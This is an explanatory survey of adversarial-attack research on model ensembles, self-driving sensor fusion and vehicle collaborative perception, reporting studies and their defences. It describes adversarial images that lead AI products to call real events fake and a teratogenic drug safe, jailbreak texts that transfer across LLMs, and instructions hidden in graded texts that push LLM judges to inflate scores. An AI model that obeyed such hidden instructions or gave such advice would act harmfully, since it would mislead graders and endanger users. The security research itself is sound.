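In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from different companies, with different designs and training data, are harder to fool together. Using a technique from 2016, they optimised images against a group of freely available image-reading models, then showed the images to products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Meta. The attack had not used the image-reading parts of these products.

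In one test they took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, such as the Moon landing, and altered them within 8/255 so that the models would associate them with the words "fake news". They asked each product five times whether each event was real. The share of answers that called the event fake was:

| Model | Fooled |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
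| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

The study questioned the models separately, but these rates imply that on average about four of the six would have voted "fake". The researchers also altered an image of an acne drug that causes birth defects to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. Packaging with large print was harder to disguise because the models could read the text, so the researchers allowed changes of up to 32/255. Five of the six models then said in every trial that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it. A majority vote would have given dangerous advice, while a system that required unanimity would not have given an answer.

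Unanimity is a useful safeguard because it is easier to make models fail than to make them all fail in the same way. Researchers altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled one of the others. Four models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96% of cases but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22 to 54%. When the models make different mistakes, a voting system may return no result rather than a false one.

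Checking another source does not help if that source relies on the same picture. An altered photograph of Donald Trump led Google's reverse image search to return results about Elon Musk.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues cite research showing that images designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions often work on one model and fail on another. These attacks transfer much less reliably than those that make a model misrecognise an object. They attribute the difference to the level at which the attack works, since misrecognition attacks exploit basic visual features that many models share.

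### Where language-model ensembles keep an advantage

An ensemble of different models can make text attacks noticeably harder. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many different attack texts it takes to break every model in a group at least once. They searched for a text that made as many models as possible comply with a harmful request, set aside the models that complied, and searched again for a text that worked on the rest.

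For eight models from five developers, this took an average of 5.4 texts, so a single text rarely broke all eight. This favours voting, because every member reads the same text and the attacker has to win a majority with it. But the averages are upper limits, because a better search might need fewer texts.

The advantage shrank when the models learned from a common teacher. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. After all eight models had trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.1, and after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 it fell to 3.8. In a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7.

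In a group of ten small models, distillation lowered the models' individual resistance by 5.3% but reduced the number of texts needed to break 85% of the group by 15.0%, so testing each model alone would have understated the effect. Shared weaknesses under attack thus seem to come partly from shared training, as do the ordinary errors that models have in common.

Committees of judges show the clearest benefit. Many companies and researchers use language models to grade essays, code or other models' answers, and the writer of a graded text can hide an instruction in it that asks for a high score. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tried four such attacks on five models. The most effective attack on the most vulnerable model succeeded 73.8% of the time, and 50.5 to 62.6% of successful attacks transferred from one model to another. They also tested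 committees of three, five and seven models, which took a majority vote on verdicts and the median of numerical scores.

According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that covers this experiment, attackers evaded single defences 32 to 67% of the time, while committees of seven differently designed models cut the success rate to as low as 10 to 19%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a success rate of 42.1% for a combination of defences that it lists separately from the committee. The committee is therefore the best defence in this comparison, but none of the four attacks that Maloyan and Namiot describe optimises a text against the whole committee. The high transfer rates suggest that such an attack would succeed more often, though how much more often is unknown without a test.

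An ensemble can also do worse than its best member, even under an attack that was not designed against the ensemble. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Under transferred attacks, the ensembles' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for each category) averaged 0.87, which was lower than that of some single models.

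### Which attackers face a higher cost

Defenders can argue that an ensemble is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even if a determined attacker can beat it. The experiments do show that attacks became harder. The attack by He and colleagues had to change images more, and the final attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random variations at each, or as many as 40,000 calculations per image.

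A varied ensemble deters someone who reuses an attack made for one popular model, since some members will probably resist it. It also hinders an attacker who can submit only one entry, such as an essay for a competition, and doesn't know which models will judge it. An attacker who can query the system but sees only its final answer has to learn about all the members from one result per query, and the operator may notice thousands of similar attempts.

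The extra effort is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who has copies of the members, or models similar enough that attacks on them also work on the members. He can prepare the input on his own computer, where nobody sees his failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure just because the attack needs that much computing. One altered photograph on a social network can also mislead everyone who asks a model about it, so the attacker spreads the effort of making it over many victims.

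Larger distortions matter only if someone looks at the input. A person might notice a strange pattern on a product photograph, but if only software checks millions of uploads, the attacker may not care how the picture looks. An ensemble of eight equally large models also costs the defender about eight times as much to run as one of them on every input, including the vast majority that nobody has tampered with.

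## Attack experiments on sensor fusion inside one vehicle

A car's sensors respond to different signals, unlike a group of models that all read the same altered photograph. A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. A lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from their reflections. Radar uses radio waves, which work in fog and measure speed well but give a coarser picture. A self-driving car finds its position by using satellite signals such as GPS and comparing its lidar scans with a stored map. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, so the car can estimate how it has moved between position readings.

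Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one estimate. Because the sensors rely on different physics, an attacker should have to fool each one separately. A sticker on a road sign changes the sign's colours but not its shape, so it hardly affects lidar, and a false satellite signal does not alter a lidar scan. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual argument that if an attacker can't fool every sensor at once, some fusion method can always use the unaffected sensors to correct the result.

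In one experiment, researchers used a single object to fool a camera and a lidar together. In two others, researchers left the lidar untouched and still misled the system, because the aggregator gave the attacked sensor too much weight.

### Voting and weighted fusion

When a car has only a camera and a lidar, there is no majority if they disagree. If the car reacts to anything that either sensor detects, an attacker can create a false obstacle by fooling one sensor but has to fool both to hide a real one. If the car reacts only to what both sensors detect, these requirements are reversed.

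Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two self-driving systems with publicly available code, process camera and lidar data separately and then combine the detections using hand-written rules, an approach called late fusion. In early fusion, a neural network merges the two kinds of data before it detects anything. This can be more accurate, but the network learns in training how much each sensor influences the result, and no written rule limits that influence.

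To estimate position, most systems use a Kalman filter, which weights each reading by its expected accuracy. The filter keeps a running estimate with a variance P, which measures its uncertainty. When a reading with variance R arrives, the filter moves its estimate towards the reading by a fraction K of the distance between them. For a single quantity, such as the car's sideways position, the fraction is:

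K = P / (P + R)

The filter also rejects readings too far from its estimate. A common limit is 1.96 × √(P + R). The table shows what one false satellite reading can do when the filter is confident and when it is not.

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate (√P) | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Standard deviation of the satellite reading (√R) | 10 cm | 10 cm |
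| Weight of the reading (K) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Largest error that passes the check | 22 cm | 62 cm |
| Largest shift from one false reading | 4 cm | 56 cm |

When the filter is uncertain, it accepts larger errors and gives them more weight, and both effects help the attacker. Because of this weighting, one compromised sensor can dominate the result even when no other sensor is compromised. The weighting is sensible when errors are accidental, since an uncertain filter should rely more on new readings.

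### False satellite positions

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in Apollo's position filter, which combines satellite, lidar and inertial data and is normally accurate to about 5 cm. They assumed that an attacker follows the car and transmits false satellite signals. They ran the real filter on recorded sensor data, replacing the satellite positions with false ones.

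The researchers first looked for the largest error that ten seconds of false satellite positions could cause. A car leaves a local road after drifting about 0.9 metres. In 76% of the ten-second windows in a recording from Sunnyvale, California, even the best attack they found fell short of this. The fusion filter received five lidar positions for every satellite position, and these corrected most of the error before the next false reading arrived.

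In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded two metres and grew exponentially. The false positions pulled the estimate so far from the truth that the filter's outlier check, which should have rejected them, began to reject the correct lidar positions instead.

These takeovers happened mainly when the filter and the lidar positioning were both unusually uncertain. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. Ordinary noise and inaccuracy, which fusion is supposed to smooth out, thus made the takeovers possible.

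Shen and colleagues then designed an attack that exploits these moments. In tests on six recordings, with two minutes per attempt, it produced an error large enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and large enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. They compared the attack with random false positions on one recording, where the corresponding rates for random positions were 3.7% and 0.2%. The attack's high rates depend on settings chosen with hindsight for each recording, and the best settings differed between all six. When they used a method for choosing the settings beforehand, the rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%.

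The attack's success also depended on the quality of the filter. Shen and colleagues tested two other filters, designed for general robotics, whose ordinary errors reached one to two metres. With these filters, even random false positions caused an error large enough to take the car off the road in more than 95% of attempts. All three filters combined the same kinds of sensors, so the list of sensors alone is a poor guide to how well a vehicle resists an attack.

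Camera images could reveal that the car is leaving its lane. But according to Shen and colleagues, the perception software in these systems only detects obstacles, and the positioning software alone determines where the car is on the road.

The inertial sensor offers another check, because a false position may imply a movement that the sensor did not measure. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, Jung and Yoon (2025) defeated this check in experiments with a Kalman filter by making the false positions consistent with the vehicle's real motion.

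*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites the attack by Shen and colleagues and a 2025 attack called Ghost Navigator as evidence that numerical consistency between sensors may not be enough to detect spoofing. It develops a way to detect false positions using a model that interprets images and text. It also describes receivers that use several antennas to check where signals come from. A false signal with plausible numbers can still arrive from the wrong direction, but many vehicles lack the hardware to detect this.

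### One object that fools camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues chose to alter the shape of objects because both cameras and lidar measure it. A dent in a traffic cone changes both the camera image and the pattern of laser reflections. They computed small changes to the shapes of a cone, a bench and a toy car that would stop the camera and lidar networks in Apollo and Autoware from detecting the objects.

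An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, because then no rule for combining the detections could recover it. In 100 recorded road scenes, the altered cone and bench succeeded every time. The toy car succeeded in 91 to 97% of scenes, depending on which networks were combined. The changes moved points on the surface by about 3 cm on average. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded in only 8% of scenes.

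They also tested parts of the attack with real sensors, and the whole attack in a driving simulator:

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size 75 cm cube, lidar on a real vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone, real camera and lidar in a laboratory | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
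| Full-size cone, Apollo in a simulator at 30 km/h | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The altered object causes a common-mode failure because the camera and lidar both depend on its shape, even though they work differently. Combining sensors that work differently helps only against attacks on a property that one sensor measures and the other does not, such as colour.

The attack assumed full knowledge of the networks, but toy cars designed for one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. The most effective defence that Cao and colleagues tried was smoothing the sensor data, which cut the adversarial cone's success rate to 66% without making a normal cone harder to detect. They did not adapt the attack to this defence, and an adapted attack might succeed more often. They also suggested adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions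 on the car. This might make a suitable shape harder to find, although an object's shape also affects how it reflects radar.

An attacker may also want the car to brake for something that isn't there. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added false cars and pedestrians to 400 recorded scenes, with matching data in the camera image and the lidar points. The system detected 85.5% of the false objects as real.

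This result is weaker evidence than it appears. Khan and Hasan inserted the data digitally, in perfect alignment, and took the false objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so a good detector should recognise them. The 85.5% also doesn't show how much the agreement between the sensors contributed, since there is no comparison with false lidar points alone. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker beside a road could produce both signals accurately enough while the car is moving, and Khan and Hasan leave this to future work.

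### A camera attack that overrides correct lidar data

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked early fusion through the camera alone because printing a pattern is cheap. The camera seemed the less promising target, since lidar measures distance directly and the best lidar-only models locate objects better than camera-only ones.

The experiments tested six fusion networks on recordings from real vehicles. Digitally placing a printed-style pattern on a target object reduced the networks' average confidence that the object was there from 0.728 to 0.156, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detection of other objects hardly changed. The lidar data still contained the target, but the networks merged it with misleading camera data before detecting objects. A camera-only network's confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so correct lidar data softened the attack only slightly.

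A late-fusion rule that accepts anything either sensor detects would probably have kept the target, because the attack did not affect the lidar. But it would also make the car react to every false object either sensor reports.

The networks differed much more when the pattern was on the road instead of on an object. Two of them, both called BEVFusion but developed by different teams, then missed many of the objects nearby. Mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other. The other four networks were almost unaffected. In the two BEVFusion networks, camera data from one part of the scene could disrupt detection in other parts, while the other four were sensitive only in the areas around objects. A fusion network that resists one attack through a single sensor can therefore still fail against another through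 the same sensor.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed volunteers crossing a closed road, with and without a printed pattern. They replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs and kept the original lidar data, in which pedestrians stood in similar positions. With the pattern, the networks' average confidence in detecting the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The pattern still worked after being printed and photographed, but it was not tested with a car driving towards it.

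### Fusion designed to resist an attacker

Marzullo's interval method limits the effect of a compromised sensor, whatever its stated accuracy. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, adapts the method to vehicles whose sensors share a data connection. Every sensor can read the others' messages, so an attacker who reports last can choose the most damaging interval that still looks plausible.

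Suppose a robot travels at 10 mph. Its two wheel sensors report intervals 0.2 mph wide, and its GPS receiver reports an interval 1 mph wide. The honest wheel sensor reports [9.9, 10.1] and the GPS reports [9.6, 10.6]. An attacker who controls the other wheel sensor and has seen both reports can send [10.4, 10.6]. The GPS interval contains this false interval, so the combined result widens to [9.9, 10.6].

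If the attacker has to report before the GPS, he doesn't know whether its interval will overlap his. If the GPS had reported [9.2, 10.2], which is also correct, his interval would have overlapped neither of the others, which would have exposed him. Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend that the most precise sensors report first.

The GPS then reports last, so an attacker who controls it sees the other sensors' intervals before choosing its own. But every point in the result must lie in at least two of the three intervals, and so in at least one of the honest wheel sensors' intervals. Each of these is 0.2 mph wide and contains the true speed, so together they span at most 0.4 mph, and the attacker can't make the result any wider than that.

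Ivanov and colleagues also used past readings. A vehicle's speed can change only so much in a short time, so earlier intervals help narrow the current one. They proved that this never makes the result less precise.

They tested both ideas in simulations of three LandShark military robots driving in a line at 10 mph. Each robot had four speed sensors, one of them under attack. A robot raised an alarm if its combined interval reached 9.5 or 10.5 mph, so the attacker could cause false alarms by widening the interval. When the least precise sensor reported first, the interval reached the upper limit in 15.3% of runs and the lower limit in 16.8%. Using past readings reduced both figures to about 3%. When the most precise sensor reported first, there were no false alarms, with or without past readings.

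The researchers then drove a real LandShark robot in a straight line with a GPS receiver and two wheel sensors, and falsified the readings of one wheel sensor. Under the stronger of two attacks, the resulting speed interval averaged 0.40 metres per second wide when the most precise sensors reported first, and 0.65 in the reverse order. Marzullo's method guarantees, under its assumptions, that the interval contains the true speed. The road test shows how precise the interval remains under attack, for one robot on a simple route.

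Uncompromised sensors can also briefly give wrong readings. Park, Ivanov and colleagues extended the approach to allow for these temporary faults, and detect attacks from inconsistencies between pairs of sensors. They tested it on data from a real unmanned ground vehicle.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) proposes a way to identify and exclude an attacked sensor when a lidar, a radar and an ultrasonic sensor all measure the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its simulations used large random errors, which are easier to spot than the small, steady bias a careful attacker might choose.

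These defences need at least three sensors that measure the same quantity. Speed meets this requirement easily because wheel sensors, satellite receivers and cameras can all measure it. Apollo's position filter has only two sources of absolute position, satellites and lidar, because the inertial sensor measures only movement. It would need a third independent source of position, which another inertial sensor would not provide.

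### What the tests leave open about real traffic

None of the three main experiments attacked a complete self-driving car on a road. Cao and colleagues cite cost and safety as reasons. The lack of road tests is typical of the field. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and criticised the lack of real-world tests and the short periods over which researchers measured the effects. They also found that only a few of the studies examined fusion.

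A sensor error causes harm only if it survives fusion and changes how the car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, traced this process through 121 papers. Lasers can make a lidar report a false vehicle, but only with a limited number of points and from a narrow range of angles. Creating a false object within five metres of a modern lidar is still difficult, so an attack that works on recorded data may not make a real car brake.

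But a test of one component can also understate the danger. Zhang and colleagues explain that a false vehicle at a harmless distance may still make the car brake hard if it persists for several frames, because the car's software tracks it and predicts that it will come too close.

Recorded data also does not reflect the car's reactions to an attack. If a false position makes the car steer, its later sensor readings will differ from those in the recording. Shen and colleagues tested this separately, and including the car's steering changed their success rates by less than four percentage points. For physical objects, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) transferred altered objects from simulation to real lidar tests and concluded that simulation can be an effective proxy. This is evidence that such objects can evade a detector, but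 not that a particular car would hit them.

If a car misses an altered cone, another safety system may still prevent a crash, such as automatic emergency braking based on radar or ultrasound. However, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency braking of popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. Even a successful emergency stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

The systems tested may also differ from those now on the road. Cao and colleagues tested versions of Apollo and Autoware from around 2020, and did not test their objects on early fusion. Driverless taxi companies rarely let outsiders test their current software. The review by Zhang and colleagues excludes cars in which a single network handles everything from sensing to steering.

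The success rates apply only once an attacker has the access that each experiment assumes. The 97% rate for false satellite positions is for an attacker who follows the car for up to two minutes, tracks its position accurately and uses well-chosen settings. The experiments do not measure how often anyone would manage this in traffic, so their success rates cannot be converted into a risk per journey.

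## Simulated attacks on vehicles that share what they see

A car's sensors are all in roughly the same place, so a wall that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually hides him from the lidar too. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what they detect by radio, and each vehicle combines the reports into one picture of the road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 106 papers and concluded that every form of sharing consistently outperforms a vehicle perceiving alone.

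Raw sensor readings contain the most information, but sending them takes a lot of radio bandwidth. Finished detections, such as a list of boxes marking other cars' positions, need the least bandwidth, but they include any mistakes the sender made. As a compromise, many researchers have each vehicle run the first layers of a neural network on its lidar scan and send the resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map. The receiving vehicle merges the feature maps and runs the remaining layers to find the objects.

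An attacker who controls one vehicle can alter its feature map so that the receiver misses real cars or detects false ones. Checking signatures doesn't stop the attacker, because the altered map is sent under the vehicle's valid identity. In most experiments all vehicles run the same neural network, so the attacker can test alterations on their own copy.

### Checking teammates against the car's own view

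Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, proposed a defence called ROBOSAC, which works as follows:

1. The car detects objects from its own data alone.
2. It picks s teammates at random and detects objects again with their feature maps included.
3. It compares the two sets of boxes. If they are close enough, it accepts the joint result.
4. If they are not, it draws another s teammates. After N failed draws it falls back on its own result.

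The car's own detection serves as a trusted reference, a report that the method assumes to be honest.

The number of draws depends on η, the fraction of teammates who are attackers. If each teammate is honest with probability 1 − η, a draw of s teammates is free of attackers with probability (1 − η)^s. The chance that N draws all include an attacker is [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N. To get at least one clean draw with probability p, the car therefore needs

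N = ⌈ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)⌉

draws, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a fifth of the teammates are attackers and the car wants three honest ones with 99% certainty. A draw is clean with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and ln 0.01 / ln 0.488 is about 6.4, so N is 7.

The formula is slightly too optimistic for a small group because it treats each teammate in a trio as if it were picked independently. With one attacker among five teammates, four of the ten possible trios exclude the attacker, so the chance of a clean draw is 0.4. Seven draws then have a 97% chance of producing at least one clean trio, and reaching 99% takes about nine.

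Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 frames of simulated traffic at an intersection, with six vehicles in each frame. The table shows the results for one attacker and three teammates per draw. Average precision is given on a scale from 0 to 100, and a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

| Draws allowed | Chance of a clean draw, by the formula | Exact chance | Frames in which ROBOSAC found a clean trio | Average precision |
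|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 40% | 45% | 69.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 77% | 74.8 |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 96% | 76.6 |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 77.3 |

Without a defence, the car's average precision was 39.7, well below the 63.5 it achieved alone. The detector in this test averages the feature maps, so a single attacker can distort the result. With seven draws, ROBOSAC came close to 78.0, the precision with three honest teammates and no attack. Using all five honest teammates would have given 81.3.

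When two of the five teammates were attackers, the formula called for 19 draws to find three honest ones, but ROBOSAC found them in only 86% of frames. The exact chance also explains this weaker result, because only one of the ten possible trios has no attackers, and 19 draws find it 86% of the time.

Hu, Tao and colleagues object in *CP-Guard* that a car usually doesn't know η, which it needs to use the formula. Li and colleagues had suggested a way to estimate it. The car tries working with all its teammates, then with one fewer, and so on until a draw passes the check. In their tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true share after about three frames or fewer.

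Hu and colleagues avoid the estimate. Their method splits the teammates in half, accepts a half that agrees with the car's own view, and keeps splitting a half that doesn't. They tested it on a different task, in which the car labels each part of a map as road, pavement, building and so on. Under three kinds of attack it scored between 38.0 and 39.3, compared with 14.3 to 29.8 without a defence. But the car scored 37.1 alone and 40.5 with honest teammates, so there was little to gain from collaborating.

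### Surviving a dishonest majority

In one test, four of the five teammates were attackers, and ROBOSAC still found the only honest one within the planned number of draws in every frame. No method that treats all six vehicles alike could guarantee this, because the attackers outnumber the honest members. ROBOSAC can because the car compares its teammates' messages with what it has seen itself instead of counting votes. Four attackers who support one another still contradict the car's own observations, so adding attackers mainly lengthens the search. Finding one honest teammate took an average of 4.7 draws with four attackers and 1.3 with one.

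The car can check its teammates' reports only against what it can see itself. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) points out that a teammate is most useful when it supplies evidence missing from the car's own view, but the car then has nothing to check that evidence against. Suppose a car detects six vehicles and its teammates add four more behind a truck. The joint result has four extra boxes, as it would if an attacker had invented them. A threshold strict enough to reject invented vehicles would also reject these real ones, and loosening it to accept them would let invented ones through.

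The choice of threshold made little difference in tests by Li and colleagues, where average precision stayed between 76.1 and 78.0. Their attacks caused so many errors that the attacks were detectable at a wide range of thresholds. The researchers warned that a future attacker might change the results subtly enough to pass the check.

### Lies about a single object

An attacker can make a left turn dangerous by hiding one oncoming car, even if he reports everything else correctly. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in simulated traffic with three to five vehicles. The defence ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, so one wrong box hardly affects the result. When the attacker altered his feature map to hide or invent one object, ROBOSAC rejected him in only 2 to 5% of cases, about as often as it rejected honest vehicles.

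Defences that keep a running trust score for each vehicle have a similar weakness, because a vehicle that lies about one object raises its score with every correct report about another. Making the score more sensitive catches more lying vehicles but also flags more honest ones that have made ordinary mistakes.

SABER, the defence that Liu and colleagues propose, looks for vehicles that repeatedly contradict the others about the same nearby object. It keeps a separate score for each such vehicle and object, and caps the vehicle's overall trust at its lowest score. Depending on the attack, SABER caught 49 to 88% of the attackers who altered one object through their feature maps, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest vehicles. An attacker may still escape detection by lying for only one or two frames or by repeatedly switching objects.

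SABER relies on other vehicles' reports rather than on the car's own view, so it can help with objects the car can't see. But if only one honest vehicle can see the disputed object, SABER has only that vehicle's report to compare with the attacker's, and may not be able to tell which is false.

### Shifts of half a metre

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents an attack that shifts the apparent position of a real car near the victim by at most 0.5 metres per frame, without hiding or inventing any objects. Software that tracks objects and predicts their paths can mistake a few small shifts in the same direction for the start of a lane change. In tests on simulated traffic data, three shifted frames produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to a prediction error of roughly 3 to 5 metres.

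Existing checks look for larger discrepancies. CAD compares the areas that vehicles report as occupied and raises an alarm if they conflict over more than about 2.7 square metres. A car that appears a metre out of place still overlaps much of its true outline, so the conflict stays below this limit. ROBOSAC matches overlapping boxes, so it treats the shifted car as the same car. LUCIA compares whole feature maps, but the attack changes fewer than 0.04% of the roughly 140,000 locations in a map, so it lowered the attacker's average trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

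Zhang and colleagues set the alarm thresholds so that 5% of ordinary cases would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the existing checks caught at most about 13% of the attacks.

The attack changed how the victim drove in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the car reacts to what it perceives. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked for a car that seemed to be moving into its lane, although the road was clear. On average it lost about half its speed within a second. In another ten runs, the attack made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear out of the way, and the victim braked late in four. The attacker's vehicle was the only one sharing data with the victim in these runs, so no other vehicle's data could contradict it.

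Zhang and colleagues also developed PoseGuard, which checks the few objects that could affect the car's driving and whose position in the joint result differs from the car's own detection. It compares the vehicles' feature maps only in the area around each of these objects. With the same rate of false alarms, it caught 58 to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and 49 to 53% in recordings of real traffic.

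PoseGuard works because the attacker has to outweigh the honest vehicles that report the true position. He does this by multiplying the values in his feature map, typically by two or three, which stands out when the comparison covers only a small area. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could usually avoid detection by leaving the values at their normal size. In tests on single frames of simulated traffic, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15% of such attacks. They still moved the car's box close to the intended position in 42 to 68% of cases, compared with 75 to 94% for the full attack, so the attacker kept more than half of his successes. The driving tests didn't examine whether this weaker attack would make a car brake.

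*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that learns where, when and for how long to insert false objects, based on the weak points that different defences reveal. The attack reduced the defences' success rates by up to 62%.

### False consensus without coordination

LUCIA judges each vehicle by how far its feature map lies from the other vehicles' maps. For example, five vehicles might share data, with a distance of 1 between two honest maps or two false ones, and 5 between an honest map and a false one. With one attacker, the attacker's average distance from the others is 5, while an honest vehicle's is 2. With two attackers, the averages are 4 and 3, so the attackers are much harder to pick out. With three, an attacker's average is 3 and an honest vehicle's is 4, so the honest vehicles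 appear to be the attackers.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *GLST* with an attack that alters the areas where the receiving car is uncertain and largely preserves those it sees clearly. They compared LUCIA and ROBOSAC with their own defence, GLST. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 1. Without an attack, average precision was 0.91.

| Attackers | No defence | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | GLST |
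|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but almost useless against two. It gave the two attackers an average trust score of 0.62, hardly lower than the 0.68 it gave honest vehicles. The attackers computed their alterations independently, but they used the same network and pursued the same goal, which probably made their feature maps similar.

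The simulated frames contain between two and seven connected vehicles, but He and colleagues do not give the number for each test. Two attackers could therefore have been anything from a small minority to a majority. Four attackers would outnumber the honest vehicles in any frame that contained all four, since at most three other vehicles could be present.

GLST adds two narrower checks to the comparison of whole maps. One looks for deviations where the car's own detection is uncertain, and the other measures how closely the pattern of a teammate's data in those areas resembles the car's own. In a test with two attackers, GLST gave the attackers an average score of 0.02 and honest vehicles 0.32. Like ROBOSAC, GLST relies partly on the car's own view, which helps explain why both performed better than LUCIA when attackers joined.

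ROBOSAC did worse against one attacker than against two, possibly because the damage from one subtle attacker often stayed within ROBOSAC's threshold, while two caused enough errors to fail the check. None of the attacks in this comparison targeted GLST specifically, so its lead may shrink against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Turning a defence against an honest car

Honest vehicles can also form a false consensus about another honest vehicle. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another study by the team behind SABER, demonstrates this. The attacker puts an object on the road that lidar detects from some directions but not from others, such as two parallel boards with a gap between them. Laser pulses from directly behind pass through the gap, while pulses from the side hit a board. The attacker sends no false data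 and controls none of the vehicles that share data.

The car behind the object truthfully reports an empty space, and the others truthfully report an obstacle. A defence that lowers trust in any vehicle that disagrees with the rest then penalises the car behind. Across four defences, the attack caused this in up to 88% of scenarios. It lowered average precision by up to 6 percentage points, because the group lost a vehicle that could see what the others could not.

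Liu and colleagues propose that each vehicle run the defence on its own data and mark any area that looks suspicious, so that the others leave that area out when they judge the vehicle. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. A dishonest vehicle gains little by marking areas itself, because the others also ignore its data about those areas.

### When the car's own data may be false

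The trusted reference fails if an attacker can corrupt it, for instance by shining a laser into the car's lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the car's own data as no more reliable than any other vehicle's. Its method, PRBI, compares each new result with the last one it accepted, since traffic changes little from one frame to the next. On a scale of 0 to 1, the measured similarity between consecutive results was about 0.8 in normal conditions and rarely more than 0.3 under attack.

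When a result changes too much, PRBI splits all the vehicles, including the car itself, into two groups and checks each group's joint result against the previous frame. It repeats this in later frames with different groups and records how often each vehicle belongs to a group that passes. The share of checks that pass also gives a rough estimate of the number of attackers. If the groups were random, each attacker would have an even chance of being in a given group, so about one group in 2^k would contain none of the k attackers. If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers.

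With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. But the ROBOSAC figure comes from its most demanding setting, in which it tries to find all the honest teammates in a single draw. When two of the five vehicles were attackers, PRBI had an average precision of 69.9 with one common fusion network. The car scored 56.4 when it worked alone, and between 10.7 and 17.0 when it was attacked without a defence. PRBI takes longer to identify attackers in larger groups. It needs about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20.

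PRBI uses the previous frame's result as its reference instead of relying on the car's sensors. It assumes that the first frame is correct and that at least one vehicle is honest. If it accepts a false result, that result becomes the reference for the next frame. An attack that shifts a car's apparent position by half a metre per frame might pass unnoticed, because each result would closely resemble the one before.

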